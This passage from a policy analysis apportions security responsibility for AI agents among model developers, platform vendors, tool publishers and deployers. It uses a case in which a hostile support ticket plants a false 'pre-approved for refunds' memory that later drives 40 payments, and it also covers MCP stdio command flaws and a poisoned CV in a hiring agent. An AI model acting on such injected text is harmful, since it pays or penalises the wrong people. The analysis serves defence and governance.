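Tracing responsibility between companies is probably harder than these experiments suggest. Most of them involve ordinary mistakes within one task, while the hostile ticket and the refunds were three weeks apart. The cause may also lie outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs in which agents used tools through MCP servers, and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that must name one of the agent's steps would be wrong in such cases.

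Access to records is a bigger obstacle than cost. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90, but their method needs a recorded trace, and many products in the Index did not clearly provide one.

This evidence partly supports the deployer view. If specialists with complete logs often cannot find the decisive error, it would be unfair to make an injured customer identify the right supplier before complaining to anyone. But the same uncertainty makes it harder for the deployer to recover its costs. A retailer may have to bear the whole loss if it cannot show whether the vendor's memory manager or the retailer's own instructions caused a customer's claim to be treated as an approval.

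### Whether a deployer can decline

Defenders of the deployer view also reply that nobody has to use an agent they cannot inspect. A company that knows its supplier is opaque and deploys the agent anyway has chosen to take the risk, so it can hardly complain about the opacity later. IMDA's advice to find another supplier or limit what the agent is used for depends on this reasoning.

The reply is convincing for an organisation like GovTech, which could delay a feature, build its own controls and test them. It is also convincing for the retailer in the refund case, whose software team built the agent and could have left out the payments tool. It is less convincing for a small firm that buys a standard product.

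Suppose a shop with five employees subscribes to a customer management service that includes an agent. The shop has no software team and accepts the vendor's standard terms. Such a customer may have controls like those in HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined in detail. A business creates a Breeze agent by filling in a template. By default, a person must approve the agent's actions, but the business can let agents run without approval. It can also restrict the agent's tools and users' roles.

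Other decisions belong to the vendor. Breeze selects the AI model automatically, and only from OpenAI's models. HubSpot says an outside firm tested the product's security, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Breeze was also one of four agents in the Index that could act autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. Staufer and colleagues conclude that an agent built on such a platform is a joint product, and that neither the platform nor the business can fully see or control the other's part.

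The shop can decline to let the agent pay refunds. If it switches off the approval step to save time and the agent then pays the wrong people, the shop should answer for that decision. It could also set a spending limit, if its payments company offers one. A limit of $600 a day would have stopped the agent in the refund case after five payments on the first day. The shop can take these precautions without technical knowledge and without being able to see the agent's memory.

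Refusing the whole product is harder. If the vendor adds an agent to a service that already holds the shop's customer records, and the shop can't switch the agent off, the shop has to change vendors to avoid it. The next vendor may be no more open, and will probably use a model from one of the same few developers, since nearly all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Because most vendors publish no safety results, the shop also can't tell which product has better safeguards, so a vendor that spends more on them may gain no customers.

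The shop's freedom to decline therefore gives it much more control over what the agent may do than over how the vendor built it. If the vendor's memory service shows one customer's details to another even though the shop chose the correct settings, the shop can apologise, notify the people affected and stop using the feature. But it cannot find or repair the fault, and it had no practical way to learn of the risk when it signed up.

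## The view that suppliers should answer

The main reason for holding suppliers responsible, whether they train the model, run the platform or publish the tools, is that they can fix a fault once and protect every customer. MemClaw's operator did this when it corrected its permission check, and the shop's vendor could do the same.

Suppliers also choose the defaults. A company that switches on a managed memory service gets the vendor's rules for extracting and merging entries, and a small customer may never change a setting. The vendor's engineers know why they wrote those rules and can test changes to them, while a customer would have to work the rules out from the agent's behaviour.

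### Who can avoid a loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this kind of argument more precise in 1970, in work on accident law. He argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution. The aim is to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low, so the party that bears the loss may not be the one that seems most to blame.

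Suppose 5,000 companies use the same memory service and false memories cost each of them $300 a year, or $1.5 million in all. The vendor could prevent these losses for $200,000 a year by recording the source of every entry. A customer acting alone would have to spend $1,000 to protect itself. If customers bear the losses, none will spend $1,000 to save $300, and the vendor has little reason to act. If the vendor bears them, it will spend the $200,000. The customers could jointly pay the vendor to record sources, but 5,000 companies on standard terms are unlikely to organise such a deal.

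The principle doesn't always make the supplier responsible. If the vendor paid for every false refund, the retailer would have less reason to set a spending limit, even though doing so might cost it nothing. The principle therefore requires a separate comparison for each safeguard.

#### Memory defaults

On a managed platform, the vendor can usually prevent faults in the memory store at the lowest cost. It can separate users' data, keep a record of each entry's source whenever entries are merged, and delete copies from backups. Its customers often cannot do these things at all. When the developer's own application runs the storage, as with Anthropic's memory tool, the system provider is responsible for this work.

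Model developers can probably also prevent some poisoning with little effort. If training explains much of the gap that Pulipaka and colleagues found between models, a developer could protect thousands of agents by improving one model.

The retailer is still best placed to prevent one mistake, which is letting a note in the agent's memory authorise a payment. Its order system already records real approvals, and the vendor may not know that the system exists.

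#### Tool permissions

A tool's publisher decides what access the tool requests and whether a narrower option exists, and the deployer decides what to grant. The publisher can add a read-only option once for all deployers, but only the deployer knows whether its agent needs to do more than read.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises servers to start with minimal access and request more when an operation needs it. It also says that if a server doesn't specify at first what access it needs, the client requests every type the server lists, because a general-purpose client usually knows too little about the service to choose. The user or the sign-in service can still narrow the request, but the support manager who connects the ticketing system may simply approve it. The server's publisher could avoid this by specifying the required access.

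The deployer can still avoid dangerous combinations of tools more easily than a supplier can. The ticket connector's publisher would have to investigate every customer's other tools to learn that one of them makes payments.

#### Tool descriptions

An honest publisher can easily correct a misleading description, since it wrote the text, but a dishonest publisher will not, and a rule that makes it pay achieves little if nobody can find it. The developer of the host application is next best placed to prevent the harm, because it can save a copy of each description and ask for fresh approval when the text changes.

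Registry operators could also inspect new submissions, but they may catch little now. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, nine of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test submission from the company's researchers.

### What suppliers accept and refuse

Suppliers' rules for reporting security flaws suggest what suppliers consider their job. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Ninety-six had no channel for reports, and only 48 mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. Among policies that addressed such flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, compared with 27% for jailbreaking, in which users get a model to break its own rules.

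Few companies refused AI reports in writing. Piao and colleagues classed 103 companies as restrictive because they rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel, but at most seven of these had a channel and rejected AI reports. Another 115 had a policy that did not mention AI, which left them free to decide after a report arrived.

In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an author from a security company writes that its researchers reported flaws in several AI tools, including ways to poison memory, and that vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were not their problem. The article doesn't name the products or vendors, so readers can't judge whether the refusals were reasonable.

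A better documented refusal came from Cursor, the code editor involved in the LiteLLM incident. The security company Mindgard said that Cursor had gone seven months without fixing a flaw that could let an attacker run code. In The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*, a spokesperson replies that "customers decide which repositories, prompts, external content, MCP servers, rules, and tools" to bring in, and that Cursor supplies controls for managing them. Customers do make those choices, but a programmer who opens an unfamiliar project has seldom read every file in it, and Cursor decides what its editor does automatically with those files.

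Some suppliers have widened their rules to cover agents. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes some serious attacks. A hostile email that worked one time in four would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to 1,000 users might hijack 250 agents.

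OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention memory, although a poisoned memory that reliably caused a leak could presumably qualify. 0DIN runs a bounty programme covering 29 agent products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, and it explicitly accepts reports of memory poisoning. Outsiders can therefore be paid for finding a memory flaw even where the supplier's own rules are unclear, but a third party's bounty doesn't oblige the supplier to fix the flaw.

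Suppliers have repaired flaws in both memory and connectors. MemClaw's operator fixed a memory flaw, and OX Security lists connector flaws that the developers of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT patched. The LiteLLM flaw let a signed-in user run commands on the server by supplying settings for a tool.

Suppliers do not always tell customers about the flaws they repair. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for reports of flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. A deployer that never learns of a flaw can't check whether anyone used it against its agent. Suppliers do disclose some flaws, however, and Help Net Security counts 22 published security advisories for Anthropic's Claude Code.

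### The dispute over MCP's defaults

The sharpest disagreement about suppliers' duties in 2026 was over how MCP starts servers. When a server runs on the same machine as the host, the host starts it by running a command, then exchanges messages with it over a channel called stdio. Some products let outsiders influence that command, and anyone who controls it can run other programs on the machine.

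OX Security says it ran commands on six live platforms this way and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. It also cites more than 150 million downloads, which is a poor measure of how many people are at risk because one user may download the software many times. The company sells a product that detects the problem.

Its researchers blame the official MCP software kits, which developers use to build hosts and servers, for running whatever command they receive. They repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the kits, for instance by allowing only commands on an approved list. They argue that one such change would protect every product built on the kits, which is an example of the cheapest-avoider argument.

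Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, it called the behaviour "expected" and the design a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking input. Other suppliers gave similar answers. *Ox Security Report*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of the suppliers, quotes LangChain, which makes a popular kit for building agents, as saying that "the application author" is responsible for checking untrusted input. The post also reports that Anthropic later changed its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections.

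The suppliers' main argument, as summarised by bdtechtalks in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, is that a universal standard should be flexible and not limit which programs developers can launch. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* adds that the kit cannot protect the host from a malicious local server, because starting the server already lets it run code. The policy warns that stdio "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to those who run servers with reduced privileges.

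Evidence from two code editors partly supports the suppliers. bdtechtalks reports that Windsurf applied a hostile change to its settings and ran the resulting command without asking the user. Cursor told the researchers that a user must accept such a change first. Both editors use MCP, so Windsurf's developer could have added that step without any change to the protocol.

Yet the researchers list related flaws in ten products. When that many developers make similar mistakes, the default is probably too easy to misuse. The maintainers could restrict commands by default and let developers deliberately remove the restriction. That would keep most of the flexibility and probably take less work than having every project write its own checks.

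Each project would have to adopt the new kit before being protected by it, so OX Security is wrong to claim that it would protect everyone "instantly". Lists of approved commands can also fail. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had a list that attackers could get round. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor where the list made an attack easier, because the editor automatically approved the commands on it.

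### What the MCP specification requires, and who maintains it

OX Security describes MCP as "created and maintained by Anthropic", but "maintained by Anthropic" is out of date. The Agentic AI Foundation took over the project, and its board gained control of budgets and membership, while MCP kept full autonomy over its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The same maintainers stayed on, and an engineer from Amazon Web Services joined the core maintainers in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

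Model Context Protocol's governance rules give the lead maintainers the final decision, so they are the ones who could change the default now, whatever Anthropic prefers as a company. The project announced in November that the next version of the specification is due on March 30, 2027.

The current version of the specification, from July 2026, already gives suppliers many duties. The words "MUST" (a requirement) and "SHOULD" (a recommendation) have their formal meaning only in capitals. The table draws on the page on tools, the project's security guidance and the specification's overview as it stood two weeks before the release.

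| Party | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Server | "Validate all tool inputs", control access, limit the rate of calls and "sanitize tool outputs" | MUST |
| Server that checks users' identity | Not accept a reference number for stored data as proof of who is calling | MUST NOT |
| Client | Treat a tool's stated properties as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST |
| Client with one-click installation of local servers | Show the exact command and get the user's approval | MUST |
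| Client | Ask before sensitive operations, show the user what it will send, check results before the model reads them, and keep logs | SHOULD |
| Host | "Obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" | "must", in lower case |

The host's duty is not formally binding, because the "must" that states it is in lower case and the Model Context Protocol's page on tools only recommends letting a person refuse a tool call. A host could let the retailer's agent pay refunds without asking anyone and still meet the formal requirements.

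The specification also requires servers to sanitize their output, which the publisher of a ticket connector, for example, cannot fully do. It only requires the client to consider checking the result, even though the client's developer may know that the agent can make payments.

None of the duties in the table covers what an agent saves to its long-term memory. The rule on reference numbers comes closest, because it protects data that a tool holds between calls. That rule matters more now that MCP has removed sessions. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* argues that the new version moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

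Even the firm requirements depend on voluntary compliance. Model Context Protocol's overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Many of the servers in Padilla's July scan let anyone use their tools without a credential. Some may have offered only public information, but a written duty to control access evidently did not lead every publisher to require a sign-in.

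### How far the suppliers' replies hold

Cursor's reply, that customers choose what to connect and allow, is strongest for tools. The retailer connected a payments tool to an agent that reads strangers' messages, and no supplier required this. The reply is weaker where a publisher offers only broad access, and weaker still for memory. A customer of a managed service may be able to switch memory off, but can't choose a better method of merging entries if the vendor offers only one.

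Suppliers can also say that none of them sees the whole system. This is largely true for tools, since neither the connector's publisher nor the payments company knew what the other's software would do in the retailer's agent. A platform vendor can likewise say that it can't tell which memory entries are dangerous, because "pre-approved for refunds" is dangerous only if the agent can pay refunds. But the vendor can record that the statement came from a customer's ticket without knowing about the payments tool.

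Open-source authors have a further objection. Someone who publishes a free connector earns nothing from the retailer's refunds and may not know that the retailer uses it. Many authors would probably stop publishing if they faced unlimited liability for losses, and users might keep using copies that nobody maintains. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its example servers takes a similar position, describing them as educational and declining vulnerability reports about them. An author could still reasonably provide a security contact and announce when maintenance ends, since both take little effort.

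This objection applies to many tool publishers but to few operators of hosted memory, who usually charge for the service. A company that builds a free memory package into a paid product can take on the duty to test it. MCP's maintainers fall in between. They give the software away, but companies including Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare support their foundation, so they can afford more than a lone programmer.

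The last reply is that prompt injection has no complete fix. Help Net Security explains that a model receives its instructions and any outside text as one stream, with no reliable way to mark part of it as data only. This applies to both memory and tools, and is a good reason not to make suppliers guarantee that no attack will succeed.

The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection is a poor reason to excuse suppliers from precautions that work without one. The combined defences that Gao and colleagues tested prevented most of the attacks on memory that would otherwise have succeeded, and a platform vendor can run them. For tools, a publisher can offer read-only access, which prevents changes to a database even when an attack on the model succeeds. Some failures, such as MemClaw's missing permission check or a delete button that leaves the text in a history table, don't involve prompt injection.

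## The view that responsibility should be divided by layer

In the refund case, only the platform vendor can record the source of each memory entry, and only the retailer knows which customers it owes money. Making either company responsible for everything would give it duties it cannot carry out. Several industry groups therefore propose dividing responsibility by layer, such as the model, the platform that runs it and the application on top, according to who controls each one.

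The idea of dividing responsibility by layer comes from the shared responsibility model used in cloud computing. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, recalls that in 2017 Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records through badly configured cloud storage. The cloud provider had supplied working access controls, but the customer had not switched them on.

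### Five layers, each with one accountable party

The most detailed proposal is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved on May 26. It has five layers, and its main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity".

| Layer | What it covers | Main party in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
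| Business and usage | Policies, legal compliance and decisions about risk | Retailer |
| Information | The data an agent may reach or keep | Retailer |
| Application | The agent's design, guardrails and connections to tools | Retailer's software team |
| Platform | The systems that run models and agents, and the separation between customers | Platform vendor |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model, including its known weaknesses | Model developer |

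The division depends on what the customer buys, and the coalition describes four operating models. With a finished service, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the provider builds and runs nearly everything, while the customer sets usage policies, governs its own data and configures the application. With an AI platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, the customer also designs and secures the application. With an agent platform, such as CrewAI Enterprise, the provider also supplies the software that coordinates an agent's steps, a catalogue of tools and ways for a person to intervene, but the customer still chooses the tools and decides when someone must intervene. With raw infrastructure, the customer rents machines, storage and networks and runs everything else.

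The retailer uses an agent platform, so the coalition assigns responsibility for the prompts that govern tool calls to the platform. If the retailer moved to raw infrastructure, it would take over that responsibility. In a finished service, the application's developer is responsible for those prompts. The customer is always responsible for what users type.

The coalition's summary chart is less clear than these descriptions. It marks all 20 combinations of layer and operating model as "provider-managed", but also marks seven of them as "customer-owned", which it defines to mean that the customer is fully accountable. A retailer that relied on the chart alone could not tell who was accountable in those seven cases.

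Accountability also depends on the agent's autonomy, which the coalition grades from 0 to 5. When a person starts every action, the organisation using the agent is accountable for what the agent does. When the agent works under supervision, the application developer is accountable. At level 4, where people handle only exceptions, the agent platform shares accountability with the developer.

The retailer's agent paid refunds without approval, so it was probably at level 4. The retailer would make its vendor partly accountable for the agent's behaviour by leaving out the approval step, even if the vendor had no say in that decision. This gives vendors a reason to build good controls for stopping agents, but it reduces the developer's share of responsibility when the developer has chosen to take more risk.

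Contributors to the framework included staff from Cisco, Intel and Meta, and reviewers included staff from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Several of these companies sell models or platforms, so they could gain from a division that leaves most duties with customers. But the framework also assigns suppliers some unwelcome duties, such as making model developers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection.

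### What agents add to a matrix of 247 controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and runs certification schemes, started from a list of safeguards. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the 2025 version. The matrix divides these objectives among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* page defines an orchestrated service provider as a company that supplies AI platforms and the software that integrates models, a definition that fits the retailer's vendor.

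The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) show how the matrix divides responsibility for a single objective, such as the requirement for independent assessments at least once a year. Model, platform and application providers hire the assessors, and the customer reads the reports, looks for gaps that affect its own use and raises concerns. The retailer would therefore read its vendor's report. Because its team built the agent, the retailer is also an application provider and would need an assessment of its own.

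The Cloud Security Alliance designed the matrix for AI services in general. In June 2026 it published the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* because agents raised questions of accountability that the matrix did not cover. According to its summary, these questions arise from agents' autonomy, their delegation of work to other agents, their persistent memory and their use of tools across organisations.

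The refund case shows why memory and tools are hard to fit into the five roles. The false note passed through one company's connector and another's memory store before it affected a payment. A list of who secures each service doesn't readily show who should follow a piece of text through all of them. The connector's publisher also doesn't clearly fit any of the five roles, because it doesn't supply a model, an AI platform or a finished AI application.

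Agent 3SRM maps the matrix's assignments onto ten layers of an agent to find duties that lack an owner. According to the companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), the first three layers cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, the next four cover agency, environment and execution, and the last three cover governance and accountability. Agent 3SRM also defines chains of accountability for when one agent delegates work to another.

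Its most important addition is the "Agent Owner", an entity with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". In the refund case, this would most naturally be the retailer, which chose the agent's task and connected its tools. The retailer could demand repairs from its vendor but could not transfer its accountability for the 40 refunds. This conflicts with the coalition's approach, which moves some accountability to the platform as the agent's autonomy increases. Because an "entity" can be a whole company, naming the retailer would not establish which of its managers is accountable.

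The alliance benefits when companies adopt its matrix, though it does not depend on selling agents. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) presents the matrix as the basis for the alliance's certification scheme, which starts with a self-assessment and continues to an outside audit. The matrix comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions. The alliance therefore has more interest in a long and detailed list than in which company gets a particular duty.

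### Anthropic's four layers

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components, using the example of an assistant that files expense claims. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness consists of the instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule against submitting a claim without the user's confirmation. The tools let the model file the claim rather than only read the receipts. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and systems the agent can reach, so the same agent has access to different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

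Anthropic (2026) gives a longer description in comments it sent to NIST in March. In that description, the harness also carries context from one step to the next and is the natural place for logs. The environment sets hard limits on what the agent can affect, for instance by isolating it from other systems or restricting its network connections. Anthropic argues that these two layers, more than the model, determine how much damage a successful attack can do. An agent that follows a hostile instruction can do little harm if it has few permissions, but much more if it can read stored passwords.

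Pik interprets Anthropic's account as making the developer responsible for the model and the deployer responsible for the other three layers. But the account doesn't assign an owner to any layer, and it describes security as depending "on choices made by every party involved". Anthropic also builds harnesses for products such as Claude Code. In the refund case, Pik's division would make the retailer responsible for parts of the harness and environment that the vendor runs. Pik co-founded Backslash, which sells software for securing the three layers that this interpretation assigns to deployers.

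The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, divides the work differently. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) assigns continuing work on memory poisoning and prompt injection to model developers, and measures such as restricted access and audit logs to deployers. It treats companies that provide tools and harnesses as a separate group.

Anthropic's main product is its model, so it has an interest in drawing attention to other layers. But it also sells complete agents, and it accepts that model developers have more work to do. In its comments to NIST, it shows another interest more directly by asking the government to favour measurement and information-sharing over mandatory designs.

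### Where memory belongs

The three proposals disagree about which layer memory belongs in. The Coalition for Secure AI assigns most of the responsibility for memory to the information layer, where application developers must limit an agent's memory to the minimum data its task requires and the organisation decides which kinds of information the agent may keep between sessions. But it also makes agent platforms, which it places in the application and platform layers, responsible for "managing state" securely. Its chart of duties for the information layer lists user training, usage policy, access management and content filtering, but not memory.

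*An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) likewise treats memory kept between sessions as part of the information layer. Chuvala, a consultant who sells help with such mappings, reports that most deployments have no policy on what agents remember, how long they keep it or who can see it. CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix*, an online guide to an earlier draft of the coalition's framework, puts document stores in the information layer but tools and agents in the application layer. The false note and the payment it caused would then belong to different layers.

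The Cloud Security Alliance's summary of Agent 3SRM gives persistent memory as a reason for the new model but does not assign it to any of the ten layers. Anthropic's April article does not discuss memory. The company's March comments place the context that an agent carries between steps in the harness, but assign the separation of memory between sessions to the environment. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness to include the software that "maintains state", which would put memory in the harness.

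The layer that memory is assigned to affects who expects to look after it. A data governance team may take charge of memory in the information layer, while the agent's engineers are more likely to maintain it if it is part of the harness. If memory belongs to the environment, both groups may leave it to the company that hosts the agent.

### The refund case, duty by duty

The table below applies the proposals to seven duties. The retailer is both the deploying organisation and the application developer, and the vendor supplies the agent platform. The alliance's column combines Agent 3SRM's summary with the matrix's guidelines for customers, and assumes the retailer is the Agent Owner. "Silent" means the proposal doesn't assign the specific work to any party, and "conflict" marks a disagreement within or between proposals.

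| Duty | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening what the agent stores | Retailer limits how much it keeps. Silent on checking whether it is true | Retailer is accountable. Silent on who does the work | Model developer makes the model more robust, and retailer checks inputs |
| Recording its origin | Silent | Retailer is accountable. Silent on who does the work | Silent |
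| Expiry | Retailer sets retention rules, and vendor supplies controls for logs | Retailer is accountable. Silent on who does the work | Silent |
| Connector review | Retailer | Retailer | Conflict: the operator of a connector directory reviews listed connectors, and the retailer tests others |
| Payment limits | Conflict: the framework gives the leading role to the retailer in one place and the vendor in another | Conflict with the coalition: retailer is accountable whatever the agent's autonomy | Retailer, through the permissions it grants |
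| Logging | Vendor supplies monitoring, and retailer configures it | Vendor and retailer each keep records for audits | Retailer keeps audit logs |
| Incident response | Retailer makes the plan, and vendor reports platform incidents | Retailer | Silent |

The most serious gap is that none of the proposals clearly makes the vendor responsible for recording where stored information came from, though the vendor could do so with little effort. The coalition makes "data providers" responsible for tracking the origin of data, but it uses that term for companies that supply or license datasets. In the refund case, the hostile customer supplied the false information, and nobody would expect an attacker to label it.

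The coalition's limit on memory would also have done little to keep the false note out. The limit concerns how much data an agent keeps, and "pre-approved for refunds" is short and relevant to the agent's task, so a team could follow the rule exactly and still store the note.

The conflict over payment limits comes from two parts of the coalition's framework. One gives agent platforms "primary responsibility" for safety controls on tool use, with developers supporting them. The other makes developers accountable for the application's safety systems, with platforms supporting them. The retailer and the vendor could each cite the framework to argue that the other should have limited the refunds.

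Anthropic points out that a paying agent can often do its job without being free to send money to anyone it likes. The retailer could apply this idea by checking each refund against the order system, whereas a cap on the refund amount would still allow some false refunds.

A connector can also miss a full review when two companies share responsibility for it. Anthropic maintains a directory of connectors it has reviewed and advises users to try others in an isolated setting before connecting them to real data. If the vendor had a similar directory, the retailer might assume that a listed connector needed no further review, even though the vendor would not know that the retailer planned to combine it with a payments tool.

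All the proposals cover logging, but the coalition's list of what an agent should record omits changes to memory. The list includes tool calls, messages between agents and occasions when a person intervened. If the agent saved the false note by calling a tool, the log would include that call. If the vendor's memory manager extracted the note instead, the retailer's log could show all 40 payments but not the creation of the note that led to them.

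Incident response has a similar weakness. The vendor must report incidents on its platform, but a memory store that correctly saves and returns a false note has not malfunctioned. The retailer would probably have to discover the problem itself, for example when its finance team compared refunds with approved orders.

### What moves when the retailer hosts the agent

If the retailer left the vendor's platform and ran the agent and its memory on rented machines, the duty to make old entries expire would change.

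| Who hosts the agent | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Retailer sets the rules, and vendor supplies the controls | Retailer is accountable. Silent on who does the work | Silent |
| Retailer | Retailer sets the rules and builds the controls | Retailer is still accountable and now fills the platform role too | Silent |

The retailer can now inspect every entry, record its source and delete all the copies. It also has to pay engineers to do this and can no longer ask a vendor to fix the memory store. The connector's publisher and the payments company take on no new duties.

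Hosting the agent is also a separate choice from hosting the model. Chuvala explains that a company using Claude directly relies on Anthropic to run the model, while one using it through Amazon Bedrock relies on Amazon. The retailer could host its own agent and memory but still send each request to Anthropic or Amazon. If the chosen service failed, the agent would stop working even though the retailer ran every other part.

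### Whether shared duties become nobody's duty

According to Security Boulevard, companies moving to the cloud were unsure whether they or their provider would be liable for a breach, and the answer was both. That answer helps only if each company knows which part it is responsible for. Otherwise, the retailer and the vendor may each assume that the other screens memory entries.

The coalition's framework is open to this objection even though it requires a single accountable party. It marks the customer's part of the information, application and platform layers as "shared" in three of the four operating models. Its list of evidence requirements names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. For highly autonomous agents, the platform and the developer share accountability by design.

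The best reply is to divide shared duties into smaller ones, each with one accountable party and several contributors. Chuvala's example is an application that runs on one company's servers and uses another company's model. No single party owns "keeping the service available", but that duty can be divided into keeping the application's servers running and keeping the model available, each of which has one owner.

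The same method works for removing the retailer's false note. The vendor can be accountable for erasing an entry from the store, the search index and backups within a day of a request. The retailer's head of customer operations can be accountable for deciding which entries to remove, with advice from the security and finance teams. The vendor has failed if a copy remains in the index after two days, while the retailer has failed if nobody asked for the deletion.

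Dividing responsibility into smaller duties makes each one clearer, but it also creates more of them, and someone has to notice when one is missing. Agent 3SRM assigns this wider accountability to the Agent Owner, who still needs a contract to enforce the vendor's duties. The coalition acknowledges that its framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves those to law, contracts and internal policy. A shop that accepts a vendor's standard terms could have every duty assigned but be unable to enforce the vendor's.

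### Whether the layers can be separated

A deeper objection is that an agent's layers affect one another too much for responsibility to be divided between them. SoftwareOne (2026) argues that the cloud model worked because its layers were separable, so contracts could define where one company's duties ended and another's began. For example, a customer's spreadsheet does not normally change how the provider's servers work. SiliconANGLE similarly contrasts the cloud's division by layer with agents, which spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers.

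In the refund case, the hostile text crossed almost every boundary. It arrived through one tool and was stored. The harness later passed it to the model, which used it to call another tool. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with memory poisoning, where the defences "were watching at the wrong moment" because they had cleared the original input long before. It also notes that a compromised tool can both run harmful code and feed hostile instructions to the model, so one fault affects two layers.

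This makes layers a poor guide to who caused a loss. In the coalition's example, a prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal personal data. The coalition holds the model developer accountable for the model's weakness, the platform for isolating customers, the application developer for guardrails and the deploying organisation for classifying the data. These precautions are sensible, but the list does not show how much each company should pay if all four fell short.

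Layers are more useful for assigning precautions, which can work even when the causes of harm overlap. A payments tool that checks for an approved order will stop a false refund whether the error came from a ticket, a stored note or the model itself, so the retailer doesn't need to know in advance which layer will fail. Anthropic similarly argues for hard limits in the environment, which can contain failures that other safeguards miss.

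Some precautions, however, depend on two layers working together. Suppose the vendor labels each memory entry with its source, and the retailer's software blocks refunds whenever the model has just read an entry that came from a ticket. This safeguard fails if the retailer's software ignores the label or if the vendor loses the label when it merges entries. A chart could show an owner for each duty even when the safeguard does not work.

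Someone therefore has to test the whole path, for instance by submitting a harmless false approval in a test ticket and checking in a later session whether the agent acts on it. The retailer is best placed to run this test because it knows what both tools do, but it needs the vendor's permission and access to the labels. The test belongs to no single layer, so the companies would have to add it to their division of duties and make someone responsible for it.

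## What the law assigns, and to whom

A division of duties is binding only if a contract or a law backs it. A small shop on standard terms has little power to negotiate its contract, and security standards and Singapore's framework don't help it because they are voluntary. The law can require a company to run a safeguard, and a regulator can then fine the company for neglecting it even if nobody has been harmed. The law can also make a company compensate the people it injures, and leave the company to work out how to avoid paying again. The European Union has the most detailed rules of both kinds, and most of the newer ones take effect between September 2026 and August 2028.

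### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies its main security duties to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Neither test depends on whether the system has a memory or can spend money.

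Handling refunds is not on the list, so the high-risk rules don't apply to the retailer's agent, even though it reads strangers' messages and pays out money without approval.

The same retailer could easily build a second agent that does fall under them, such as one that uses the vendor's platform to rank job applicants and keeps notes from one hiring round to the next. Suppose an applicant's CV contains hostile text that causes the agent to store a false note that a certain college's certificates are worthless. In the next round, the agent marks down every applicant who studied there.

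A vendor that sells a general-purpose agent may be covered too. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's marketing promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, agentic systems are assessed as a whole, so the retailer could not avoid the rules by splitting the hiring work among five smaller agents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

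Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to suppliers that place systems on the EU market, wherever those suppliers are established. None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

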